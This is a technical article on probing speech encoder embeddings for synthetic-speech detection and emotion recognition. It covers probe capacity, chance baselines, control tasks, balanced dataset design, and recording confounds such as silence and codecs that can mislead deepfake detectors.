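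### Perfect scores on meaningless labels

The formula assumes that the probe has found the best weights. With few clips, a probe can separate its training data perfectly even if the labels are random. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens. In the form that *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) gives, the number of ways to divide N points into two classes with a flat boundary through the origin of an M-dimensional space is

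C(N, M) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{M−1} (N−1 choose k)

out of 2^N possible labellings. The points must be in general position, which means that no M or fewer of them are linearly dependent. A probe's constant term frees the boundary from the origin and counts as one more dimension.

For the four corners of a square, N is 4 and M is 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. No straight line can produce the other two, which give each diagonal pair of corners its own label.

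*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the proof, which adds one point at a time. Any boundary that separates the old points also puts the new point on one side or the other, so every old labelling extends in at least one way. A labelling extends in both ways if some boundary that produces it passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a point removes one dimension, so C(N, M − 1) labellings extend in both ways, and C(N + 1, M) = C(N, M) + C(N, M − 1). Repeating this step gives the formula.

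For embeddings of 768 numbers, M is 769. A linear probe can fit every labelling of up to 769 clips and half the labellings of 1,538. The share of labellings it can fit drops sharply around 1,538 clips, from above 99.9 per cent at 1,400 to below 0.01 per cent at 1,700, by the normal approximation in the lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. A perfect score on 1,000 training clips is therefore no evidence that the embedding contains the property.

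A probe may have less capacity than this on real embeddings, because they don't fill the space evenly. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's result to data on lower-dimensional structures. The halfway point is then twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component of the structure spans. If all embeddings lay exactly in a 100-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would be around 200 clips instead of 1,538. If they lie only near such a subspace, the probe still has its full capacity in principle, but it needs very large weights to use the small deviations, and the penalty discourages large weights.

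Cover's result applies to the training set. On new clips with random labels, a probe will score no better than chance. Testing on new clips is a weaker safeguard when they repeat voices or sentences from the training set and share their labels.

### Baselines that give a score meaning

The simplest baseline is chance. For a balanced accuracy a with K classes, the corrected score is

(a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

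The corrected score, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. If a probe classified some clips correctly without guessing and guessed evenly among the classes on the rest, its corrected score would be the share of clips it classified without guessing. The corrected score for authenticity is (0.9981 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.996. For emotion, it is 0.53 if there were seven classes and 0.54 if there were eight. Ge and colleagues list "other" as an eighth possible answer for emotion classifiers.

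The missing class counts do not affect the ranking of the four probes. The vocoder probe's corrected score would be 0.93 with two classes, the fewest possible, and higher with more. The dataset must have included at least three generators, so the generator probe's corrected score is at least 0.63. The emotion probe's corrected score can't exceed 0.60, however many classes it had. Vocoder and emotion scores still aren't fully comparable, because the correction does not adjust for how ambiguous the labels are.

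When one class dominates, plain accuracy should be compared with the share of clips in that class rather than with 1/K. About 84 per cent of the speech collection that Chiu and colleagues used comes from sources whose clips are all labelled neutral. If their validation set had the same mix, a probe that always answered "neutral" would score about 84 per cent, and their emotion accuracies of 91 to 96 per cent on that set would be only about 7 to 12 points higher. The basic wav2vec 2.0 scored 92.8 per cent, which would fall to 0.55 if 0.84 replaced 1/K in the correction for chance.

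To measure chance empirically, the researcher shuffles the training labels, repeats the whole procedure and scores the probe on the real test labels. After many repetitions, the spread of the scores shows how far above chance a probe can get by luck. If the researcher chose the layer by its test score, the shuffled runs will also average above 1/K, which exposes the bias.

Shuffling labels across the whole dataset breaks their link to everything else, including nuisance factors. A more specific control keeps some of those links. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on language models to predict which hidden states from the model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone.

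One control in that study gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The study scored probes by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On average, the real probes scored 0.284 higher than the shuffled control for one model and 0.263 higher for another.

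For synthetic speech, the equivalent would be to shuffle the emotion labels within each generator's clips, separately in the training and test sets. If one generator produced most of the angry clips, it would still have most of the angry labels. The score on the shuffled labels would show how much a probe can gain from recognising the generator, and a score on the real labels would count as evidence of emotion only to the extent that it was higher.

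#### Control tasks

Random labels can also measure how much a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from ELMo, an early text encoder. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

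| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 1 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so its small gain may be due to memorisation. This is a good reason to use linear probes, although they also memorised a lot. Which ELMo layer is better also depends on the measure, since layer 1 has higher accuracy and layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which would help a probe predict both the real and the random tags.

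A control task for speech could assign a random emotion label to each speaker or each sentence. Labelling by speaker is useless if the test speakers are new, because a probe cannot learn the random label of a speaker missing from its training data. Labelling by sentence works if the same sentences appear in training and testing, as can easily happen with the 200 words of TESS. A high control score would suggest that the probe could reach its emotion score partly by memorising sentences.

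*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity contradicted other evidence. A probe based on prompting scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, but a separate test had suggested that it relied least on its own learning. The paper suggests that this happened because random labels do not guarantee that the embedding lacks relevant information. An embedding that identifies words makes any labelling of words easier to learn. Likewise, a high control score for random speaker labels could reflect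 how clearly an encoder represents speakers as much as how well the probe memorises.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the inner workings of AI models, presents them as a baseline for probes in general. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong if the probe could have relied on a correlated factor, such as which generator produced the audio.

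#### Untrained encoders, acoustic features and description length

An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Its output still keeps much of the information in the waveform, so a probe can do well on it. If a vocoder probe scored 90 per cent with an untrained copy of emotion2vec, a score of 96 per cent with the trained one would be weak evidence of what the encoder learned, because it would mainly reflect how easy the vocoder's trace is to find in the audio. Ge and colleagues report no baseline from an untrained encoder.

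It also helps to compare the score with that of an encoder trained for another purpose. Chiu and colleagues probed five networks trained only to recognise speakers. These probes classified emotion in the validation clips with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 to 96 per cent for probes on general speech encoders. Either the speaker networks keep a lot of emotional information, or the probes may have relied on differences between the source recordings, since most of the neutral clips came from different collections than the emotional ones.

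Plain acoustic features, such as pitch, loudness and the average spectrum, show what a probe could achieve without a neural encoder. When Shen and colleagues tried to identify speakers from 25 acoustic measurements of a single frame, accuracy was 6.1 per cent. Always naming the most frequent speaker would score about 0.4 per cent, and every layer of wav2vec 2.0 scored at least 46.7 per cent. The encoder clearly helps here, partly because its Transformer layers draw on the rest of the recording, while the acoustic measurements cover only 20 milliseconds. Acoustic features averaged over the whole clip would be a fairer baseline for a clip-level probe, and might be a strong one for detecting vocoder traces.

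All these comparisons use accuracy, which doesn't measure how much effort a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the embeddings, but only the sender has the labels. With seven emotions and no probe, sending each label takes log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. If both sides have a probe that gives the correct emotion a probability of 0.9, sending the label takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits.

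In the online version of this method, the sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides fit the same probe to those labels, use it to encode the next block, refit it on everything so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ_{i>t₁} log₂ p(y_i | e_i)

where each probability comes from the probe fitted to the earlier blocks. Voita and Titov started with 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. A property with a strong, simple pattern has a short description because the probe predicts well after a few examples.

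Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), so selectivity was negative. But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, which shows that the random tags were much harder for the probe to learn, despite its higher accuracy on them.

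Applying this measure to emotion2vec could show whether a probe can learn to identify the vocoder from a few dozen clips but needs thousands to identify the emotion. Ambiguous emotion labels would still require extra bits with any encoder.

### Predicting the embedding from the factors

Shen and colleagues argue that scores for different properties don't have a common scale, even after a correction for the number of classes. Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction and predicts the embedding from all the factors together:

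ê = B·f + c

For synthetic speech, f could be a list of ones and zeros that marks the clip's vocoder, emotion, speaker and sentence. Ridge regression finds the matrix B and the constants c. The researcher then computes the unexplained variance on test clips,

UV = Σ_i |e_i − ê_i|² / Σ_i |e_i − ē|²

where ē is the average embedding. To measure a factor's contribution, the researcher removes its columns from f, fits the model again and notes how much UV rises. Because every factor faces the same task of reconstructing the same embeddings, the increases are in the same units. They also measure what a factor adds beyond the others, so a factor gets no credit for information that the rest already supply.

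In wav2vec 2.0, the speaker was easier to decode than the phone but contributed less to the embedding. The decoding probe predicted the speaker with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy and the phone with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, removing the phonetic features increased the unexplained variance (UV) more than removing the speaker did, at every layer.

The contrast was sharper in fine-tuned versions of the encoder. After fine-tuning for speaker identification, the speaker explained almost all the variance in the top layers, where UV was near 0 with the full set of factors and near 1 without the speaker. An ordinary probe could still decode phones from those layers well above the baseline, though phonetic features explained almost none of the variance. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, the speaker was still decodable but explained very little of the variance.

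In the 768-dimensional example, leaving out authenticity would raise UV by about 0.0001, which a researcher might easily dismiss as noise. Yet an ordinary probe would decode authenticity with 99.8 per cent accuracy. An encoding probe on emotion2vec could therefore test whether the vocoder takes up more of the embedding than emotion does, which the four accuracies don't show.

Removing a factor leaves the model with fewer inputs, which might raise UV by itself. Shen and colleagues checked this by shuffling the factor's values among the samples instead of removing them, and got nearly the same results. A more serious problem is that a detailed description of a factor explains more than a coarse one. When they compressed their description of each word from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57 per cent of the original, and with 10 numbers it fell to about 29 per cent. They therefore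 trust comparisons of the same factor across encoders more than rankings of different factors.

An encoding probe with seven emotion labels could underestimate how much of the embedding varies with emotion, because a label such as "angry" omits the intensity and the kind of anger. A vocoder's name, by contrast, may describe its effect fairly completely.

The method also has trouble separating correlated factors. If each generator uses only one vocoder, the generator's name already determines the vocoder, so removing the vocoder from the list of factors barely changes UV. The vocoder's measured contribution would then be about zero even if its effect were large. To separate the two, a dataset needs the same vocoder used with several generators, and several vocoders applied to the same source material, which copy synthesis can provide.

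A factor that explains only a small share of the variance can still do harm, because an emotion classifier may have a large weight on the narrow dimension in the example. An encoding probe does not involve the classifier, so researchers also need to alter the embedding itself, for example by concept erasure, and measure how the classifier's predictions change.

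## Building a balanced probe dataset

A probe can predict one label by detecting another, even when the classes within each label are equal in size. Suppose generators A and B each produce 200 clips, and half of the 400 clips are angry and half are sad. If A produces 190 of the angry clips and 10 of the sad ones, a probe that detects only the generator can label the emotion correctly in 95 per cent of clips.

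Balancing has to remove every such link, whether it connects two labels or connects a label to a detail of the recording, such as its length. The condition is that the label y and the nuisance factor z are independent:

P(y | z) = P(y) for every value of z

If z is independent of emotion, a rule that guesses the emotion from z alone gives the same mix of answers for every true emotion, so its balanced accuracy is exactly at chance. The usual way to make the two factors independent is to cross them, combining every value of one with every value of the other in equal numbers.

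### Seven matched groups of clips

Suppose 24 actors each record the same 10 sentences in seven emotions, which gives 240 human clips per emotion. Six generators then produce the same sentences in the same voices and emotions, using recordings of the actors as references. The researcher gives the generators the original script instead of automatic transcripts, because transcription errors would change the words only in the synthetic clips.

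| Group | Vocoder | Clips for each emotion | Clips for all seven emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | none | 240 | 1,680 |
| Generator A | 1 | 240 | 1,680 |
| Generator B | 1 | 240 | 1,680 |
| Generator C | 2 | 240 | 1,680 |
| Generator D | 2 | 240 | 1,680 |
| Generator E | 3 | 240 | 1,680 |
| Generator F | 3 | 240 | 1,680 |
| Total | | 1,680 | 11,760 |

Every emotion now occurs equally often in every group, voice and sentence, so none of these predicts the emotion. Authenticity is still unbalanced, because six of the seven groups are synthetic. A probe that always predicts "synthetic" is correct on 10,080 of the 11,760 clips (85.7 per cent), but its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent.

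The imbalance also affects training, since a probe can reduce its average error by predicting "synthetic" more often. One remedy is to weight each clip by N/(2N_c), where N is the number of training clips and N_c the number in the clip's class. Here a human clip would get a weight of 3.5 and a synthetic one 0.58. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) used the same formula for a dataset with about nine synthetic clips for every human one. Another remedy is to keep only one synthetic version of each human recording and take 40 clips per emotion from each generator. That equalises the classes but discards five-sixths of the synthetic clips.

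### Nested labels and copy synthesis

A clip's generator determines its vocoder and its authenticity. These factors are nested, meaning that each generator occurs with only one vocoder and one authenticity label, so no choice of clip counts can make them independent of the generator. If the six generators had six different vocoders, a vocoder probe would be a generator probe.

In the table, two generators share each vocoder, so the generator and vocoder labels differ. A probe could still predict the vocoder well by recognising all six generators and sorting them into pairs. Training the vocoder probe on generators A, C and E and testing it on B, D and F prevents this. A balanced accuracy clearly above 33.3 per cent would then require a trace shared by both generators in a pair. That trace might come from something other than the vocoder, such as a shared flow-matching design.

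Copy synthesis gives firmer evidence because several vocoders can process the same human recording. Wang and Yamagishi (2022) used it to build the Voc.v4 dataset in *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*. They took 2,580 human recordings by 20 speakers from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection for detecting synthetic speech, and passed each through four vocoders: HiFi-GAN, WaveGlow, Hn-NSF and NSF-HiFiGAN. The 10,320 copies have the same speakers and words as the originals and almost the same timing, so a probe cannot use any of these to identify the vocoder.

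Pairs of human and fully generated clips are less clean. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRIDEX* that the two clips may differ in timing, prosody and even content, so a difference in the spectrogram need not come from the vocoder. To locate each vocoder's changes, they used Voc.v4, divided every spectrogram into 16 regions and listed the three that differed most from the original. Two HiFi-GAN copies typically shared two of these three regions, far more than expected by chance, while copies from Hn-NSF and NSF-HiFiGAN typically shared only one.

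However, a vocoder's name does not fully describe its trace. Wang and Yamagishi made three versions of their dataset with the same four vocoder designs but trained the vocoders differently for each. They trained detectors on each version and tested them on In the Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. The EER was 36.46 per cent when the vocoders were trained only on a general speech collection, 22.26 per cent when they were trained only on the recordings they were to copy, and 19.45 per cent when they were trained on both, as in Voc.v4. Two generators that both list "HiFi-GAN" may therefore leave different traces, which could explain why a vocoder probe fails on an unseen generator.

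Voc.v4 has no emotion labels, but the same method works on acted speech. Passing the 1,680 human clips in the example through three vocoders would give 5,040 copies, with 240 for each combination of vocoder and emotion. A vocoder probe trained on these copies could not learn to recognise a generator's language model, because no language model was used to make them. But the copies are made from real spectrograms, while a generator predicts its own, so the probe may transfer imperfectly to generated speech.

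A more complete design would save each generator's predicted spectrograms and pass them through all three vocoders. This would cross generator with vocoder, provided that the vocoders accept the same spectrogram format. Authenticity still could not be crossed with generator, because no generator produces human recordings. The best available check is to test an authenticity probe on generators excluded from its training data.

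### Splits by speaker, sentence and generator

A dataset with balanced counts can still have near-copies of test clips in its training set. Each recording in the example exists in seven versions, one human and six synthetic. If a researcher randomly assigns 80 per cent of clips to training, the chance that a test clip's six other versions are all in the test set too is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. So almost every test clip has a counterpart in training with the same speaker, sentence and emotion.

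A random split can distort comparisons between probes as well as individual scores, because its effect depends on the label. A clip's counterparts share its emotion label, so an emotion probe can score higher by matching a test clip to its source. But all six counterparts of a human clip are synthetic, so the same matching would lead an authenticity probe to the wrong answer. If Ge and colleagues split their clips at random, the true gap between authenticity and emotion might be wider than the one they found.

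A grouped split avoids this by keeping, at a minimum, all versions of a recording on the same side. It can also hold out whole speakers to test the probe on new voices, or sentences to test it on new words. Holding out a generator shows whether an authenticity or emotion probe works on audio from an unseen generator. A probe that identifies the generator can't be tested this way, because it cannot predict a class missing from its training data.

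Holding out both speakers and sentences uses up data quickly. If 4 of the 24 speakers and 2 of the 10 sentences are reserved for testing, the test set has 8 clips for each combination of group and emotion, or 392 in all. Training can use 7,840 clips. The remaining 3,528 go unused because they pair a held-out speaker with a training sentence or the reverse. Rotating the held-out speakers and sentences tests every clip once. This takes 30 fits, which is practical because linear probes train quickly.

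Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how splitting data by speaker affects the accuracy of emotion classifiers. They retrained seven classifiers from five published papers, once with random splits and once with new speakers in the test set. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 points lower on new speakers. The classifier most like a probe, which used a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder, lost 7 points on a collection with 10 speakers, 14 on RAVDESS with 24, and 26 on a collection with only 4.

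Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the losses to memorised speakers, but each actor in these collections expresses every emotion, so identity alone reveals little. Memorising how a particular actor sounds when angry would help a classifier more. Part of the loss may also come from the difficulty of learning about emotion from two or three voices, which is a real limitation rather than data leakage. Under the random split, some of the classifiers also had altered copies of the same clips in both training and test sets. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) controls for the amount of data in a related task, detecting depression from speech, and still finds a substantial drop on unseen speakers.

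### TESS and EmoFake as designs

TESS is perfectly crossed, but a random split still leaks information between the training and test sets. *Toronto emotional speech set (TESS)* (Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller, 2010) lists 2,800 clips, one for every combination of two actresses, 200 words and seven emotions. Each clip shares its actress, emotion and opening words, "Say the word", with 199 others. For a clip in the test set, a random 80/20 split puts about 160 of those 199 in the training set.

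Such clips are so alike that a classifier hardly needs an encoder to recognise the emotion. *Speech Emotion Recognition Using MFCC Features and LSTM-Based Deep Learning Model* (Adelekun, Ademola and colleagues, 2026) summarises the average shape of each TESS clip's spectrum in 40 numbers. With a random 80/20 split, a standard nonlinear classifier recognised the emotion from these numbers in 98 per cent of test clips. Ge and colleagues' near-perfect score on human TESS clips is therefore weak evidence that emotion2vec represents emotion in general.

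Holding out words from TESS helps little, because every recording opens with the same phrase. Holding out a speaker leaves one actress for training and one for testing. The actresses were 26 and 64 years old, so a low score could reflect differences in age, acting style or voice, and a researcher can't separate these with only two people. TESS is useful for comparing versions of the same phrase, but it can't show how well a probe works on new speakers.

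*Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026) matches human and synthetic emotional speech from the EmoFake dataset. The synthetic clips come from two voice converters that turned neutral recordings into angry, happy, sad and surprised ones. For each emotion, the selection has 700 human clips and 700 from each converter, with the same speakers and sentences throughout. Comparing human anger with synthetic anger therefore rules out differences in words, voice or intended emotion.

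This alignment left few speakers, as in TESS, because only two people in EmoFake had neutral source recordings converted into all four emotions. The balanced dataset also has no synthetic neutral speech. Its clips match in intended emotion but not necessarily in strength, and Nallaguntla and colleagues report no listening test. If the converters produced weaker anger than the human speakers did, a classifier could separate the two by intensity without detecting any trace of synthesis.

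The study also uses nonlinear classifiers, one for each of 38 speech sounds, rather than linear probes on whole clips. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 65.0 to 95.7 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Nallaguntla and colleagues do not say how they split the clips into training and test sets. All eight scores for the vowel in "boy" are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that they used only 16 test segments for it. The margin of error would then be about 20 points either way, so the ranking of rare sounds is unreliable.

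### Recording details that can replace authenticity

Clips matched for speaker and sentence still differ in how they were made and stored. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes traces inherent in synthesis, such as a vocoder's phase errors, from incidental choices in preparing the clips, such as the amount of silence or the volume setting. An incidental choice can predict authenticity perfectly in one dataset but not in another.

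#### Silence

Silence is the best-documented example. In the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data, Elabid and Arar measured a median of 0.77 seconds of silence at the start of human clips and 0.05 seconds at the start of synthetic ones. A logistic regression that used only the silence at both ends of each clip had an EER of 18.8 per cent. Its EER was 49.2 per cent, no better than guessing, on the In the Wild dataset, where synthetic clips tend to have more leading silence than human ones.

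Elabid and Arar then trained a small two-layer classifier on each of the 12 layers of a frozen WavLM encoder. Trimming the silence from the test clips alone raised the EER at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 points. When they also trimmed the training clips, which made the comparison between layers fairer, the EER rose from 3.15 to 15.97 per cent at layer 1 and from 1.48 to 5.99 per cent at layer 4. Layer 1 had seemed almost as good as layer 4 with the silence left in, so a probing study on the original clips would have greatly overestimated how much information about synthesis the early layers contain.

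Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of digital silence to the end of each synthetic clip, leaving the speech unchanged. With a frozen XLS-R encoder, this raised the detection cost, a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, from 0.109 to 0.26. A fine-tuned detector whose training included randomly trimmed clips was less sensitive, but its cost still rose from 0.203 to 0.28.

Collecting more data does not help if the new clips have the same bias. The later ASVspoof 5 collection has silence trimmed from its evaluation data but not from its training data. Rubio and colleagues found that adding this training data to ASVspoof 2019 made silence an even stronger cue to authenticity.

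Copy synthesis largely prevents detectors from relying on silence, because the copies keep the silence of the originals. In Wang and Yamagishi's tests, trimming silence from the evaluation clips raised the EER from 2.98 to 15.56 per cent for a detector trained on the original ASVspoof 2019 data, but only from 4.36 to 9.52 per cent for one trained on Voc.v4.

#### Duration, loudness and reverberation

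A fixed-length embedding can still reveal the clip's duration. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) divided each speaker's recordings into a shorter half and a longer half, then tested whether seven speaker recognition encoders could distinguish them. The equal error rate (EER) should have been 50 per cent because the voice was the same, but it was between 30 and 39 per cent. They recommend using the same sentences for human and synthetic speech to keep durations similar.

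Batch processing can make this worse. Software often pads short clips with zeros so that every clip in a batch is the same length. In WavLM, an early normalisation step averages over the padding too, so the zeros alter the features of the speech. Elabid and Arar found that padding to four seconds changed the features at layer 4 by 31 per cent of their average size. Masking the padding in the later layers only reduced the change to 15 per cent. Encoding each clip separately avoids the problem.

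Loudness and reverberation are also easy to decode. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, fitted linear probes to frozen CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with text descriptions. They changed one property of each clip at a time. After adding reverberation, they restored the clip's original level so that the probe couldn't infer reverberation from loudness. On read speech from speakers absent from training, the probes explained 92 per cent of the variance in each of loudness and reverberation time. The average error for reverberation time was 0.12 seconds, on a range from 0 to 2 seconds.

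If the human clips were recorded in an ordinary room and the synthetic ones sound like studio recordings, an authenticity probe on CLAP could score well by detecting room acoustics rather than synthesis. Martel and colleagues found the same pattern in eight other encoders, except that the encoders designed to ignore volume discarded loudness.

#### Codecs and sampling rates

Compression can make human speech look synthetic to a detector. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* found that compressing human speech at a low bit rate with DAC, a neural codec, moved the detector's representation of it close to that of synthetic speech.

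*Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also describes the opposite effect for X-Codec, which changed human speech less but hid some of the evidence in synthetic speech. According to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), detectors trained on speech resynthesised by codecs associate codec artefacts with the fake class, which makes them more likely to reject genuine compressed speech. A similar flaw arises when a dataset takes its human clips from compressed online videos and its synthetic clips straight from the generator, because codec artefacts then mark the human class.

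Sampling rates leave traces even after the researcher converts all clips to 16,000 samples a second. For an earlier version of their dataset, Wang and Yamagishi used vocoders that run at 24,000 samples a second, so they had to convert the human recordings to that rate before copying them, then convert the copies back down. Only the copies in the dataset had been through this process. Detectors trained on them mostly did worse than detectors trained on copies made at 16,000 throughout. The two sets also used different vocoders, but a further comparison with HiFi-GAN at both rates supported resampling as the explanation.

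#### Equalising the clips without erasing emotion

Most of these differences are easy to remove. The researcher can start from uncompressed files, apply the same conversions to human and synthetic clips, and trim the silence at both ends of each clip. Reverberation is harder to remove, so dry studio recordings are the safest source.

Loudness and duration need more care because they also express emotion. Anger is often loud and sadness slow, so giving every clip the same level or length would remove some of the cues the emotion probe should detect. Matching each synthetic clip's level to that of its human counterpart is better because it equalises the groups but keeps the differences between emotions. Aggressive trimming can also remove emotional cues, such as the quiet end of a sad sentence.

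Before fitting any probe to embeddings, the researcher can train a classifier on silence, duration, loudness and similar measurements alone. Its balanced accuracy should be near chance for authenticity, vocoder and generator. The check should include a nonlinear classifier, because a linear one can miss information that a nonlinear one finds. On speech, Martel and colleagues' linear probe failed completely to predict the spectrum's average frequency in hertz, while a nonlinear probe explained 89 per cent of its variance.

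### Filtering out weak emotion

A clip labelled "angry" that sounds calm lowers the emotion probe's score even if the embedding represents the clip accurately. Ge and colleagues had people discard such clips, which makes the labels more trustworthy. Filtering with emotion2vec instead would be circular, because it would keep only the clips that emotion2vec already handles well.

But the filter can undo the balance. The accuracies that Ge and colleagues report for each emotion in human TESS speech are consistent with a test set of 40 clips per emotion. Their accuracies for synthetic TESS speech are consistent with 37 neutral, 36 angry, 31 disgusted, 28 surprised, 27 sad, 20 fearful and 17 happy clips, which add up to the 196 clips inferred earlier. TESS itself has equal numbers of each emotion, so the filter probably caused most of this imbalance.

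Restoring the balance can mean discarding most of the recordings. If each generator's clip passes 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six versions of a recording pass only 12 per cent of the time, which would leave about 28 of the 240 recordings per emotion. Keeping equal numbers without matching the recordings would save more clips, but the generators would then differ in their speakers and sentences.

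Filtering also leaves clips that express emotion more clearly than the generator's typical output, so a probe's accuracy on them is probably too high for ordinary synthetic speech. Filtering only the synthetic clips may also make them more expressive than the human ones, and emotional intensity would then become a cue for whether a clip is synthetic. The human clips should therefore pass the same test, with listeners who don't know which clips are synthetic.

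Instead of discarding clips, researchers can ask listeners to rate them. *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* includes ten ratings of each recording's emotional validity, intensity and genuineness from untrained listeners. With similar ratings for synthetic clips, a researcher could keep the full balanced dataset and report the emotion probe's accuracy at several levels of intensity. If accuracy on synthetic speech stayed low even for the clips rated most intense, weak expression could not be the main reason.

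## Probes for real versus synthetic audio

One authenticity probe on emotion2vec scored 99.81 per cent. A probe can reach that score by learning the traces of the generators in its training data, so the score doesn't show how well it would do on an unseen generator. If it also works on one, the embedding probably represents something that synthetic clips have in common; otherwise, the probe has only learned to recognise particular systems.

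### A linear probe on 84 generators

In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the 2,580 human and 22,800 synthetic training clips of ASVspoof 2019, then tested them on another speech collection with much newer generators. They cut or padded each clip to four seconds, averaged the frames in each layer of frozen XLS-R, and fitted logistic and ridge regression to each layer separately.

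On the evaluation clips of the same collection, the best probe, a logistic regression on layer 6, had an EER of 4.78 per cent. Only one of the five best single systems that Pagon and colleagues list for this test did better, at 4.04 per cent. That comparison favours the probe, because those systems date from the 2019 challenge. Beheshti and colleagues cite an EER of 0.83 per cent, about a sixth of the probe's, for AASIST, a later specialised detector. But AASIST loses this lead on In the Wild, where its EER rises to 34.8 per cent.

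The second test used the English part of MLAAD, a collection of synthetic speech, with clips from 84 generators. Ridge regression on layer 18 detected 88.84 per cent of the clips on average, and the median across generators was 93.1 per cent. It detected every clip from several systems, including WhisperSpeech and E2-TTS, but only 52.0 per cent from Microsoft's VibeVoice 1.5B, 48.2 per cent from Kyutai-TTS and 39.2 per cent from DeepGram.

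This test has no human clips, so it can't measure false alarms. A probe that called everything synthetic would score 100 per cent. Randomly labelling clips "synthetic" at the rate found in the training data would score 89.8 per cent, slightly more than the probe. The wide range of scores across generators shows that the probe responds to the audio, but the average is weak evidence of how well it would separate synthetic from human speech. Picking the best layer by this score also favours layers on which the probe predicts "synthetic" more often.

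Beheshti and colleagues did include human clips when they moved probes between datasets, and their logistic regression scored close to chance. The two results are compatible if a probe labels most clips from an unfamiliar dataset as synthetic, including human ones. If it detected 89 per cent of the fakes but misclassified 89 per cent of the human clips, its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent. The two studies also pooled the frames differently, so this is only a possible explanation.

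A shifted threshold could produce the same result. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold the probe learned from its training data, while the EER uses a threshold chosen on the test set. If new microphones or file formats raise every score by the same amount, balanced accuracy can fall to 50 per cent while the EER stays the same. A probe with low balanced accuracy on new data may therefore still rank the clips well.

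### The Fréchet margin

To find out why some generators were easier to detect than others, Pagon and colleagues treated the embeddings of each generator as a Gaussian cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ. The Fréchet distance between two clouds is

d = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂) − 2·tr[(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The first term measures how far apart the centres are, and the rest measures how much the shapes differ. For a new generator g, the margin is

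Δ(g) = d_real(g) − d_fake(g)

where d_real is the distance to the human training speech and d_fake the distance to the nearest training generator. A positive margin means that the new generator resembles a known fake more than it resembles human speech.

In one dimension with equal spreads, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference between the means. Suppose human speech has its mean at 0, the only training generator has its mean at 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The probe's boundary is then at 2.

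| Mean of the new generator | d_real | d_fake | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | mostly detected |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | −8 | mostly missed |
| −10 | 100 | 196 | −96 | always missed |

The last generator is the furthest from human speech, but the probe misses all of its clips because they fall on the human side of the decision boundary. Distance from human speech alone is therefore a poor guide to how well the probe can detect a generator.

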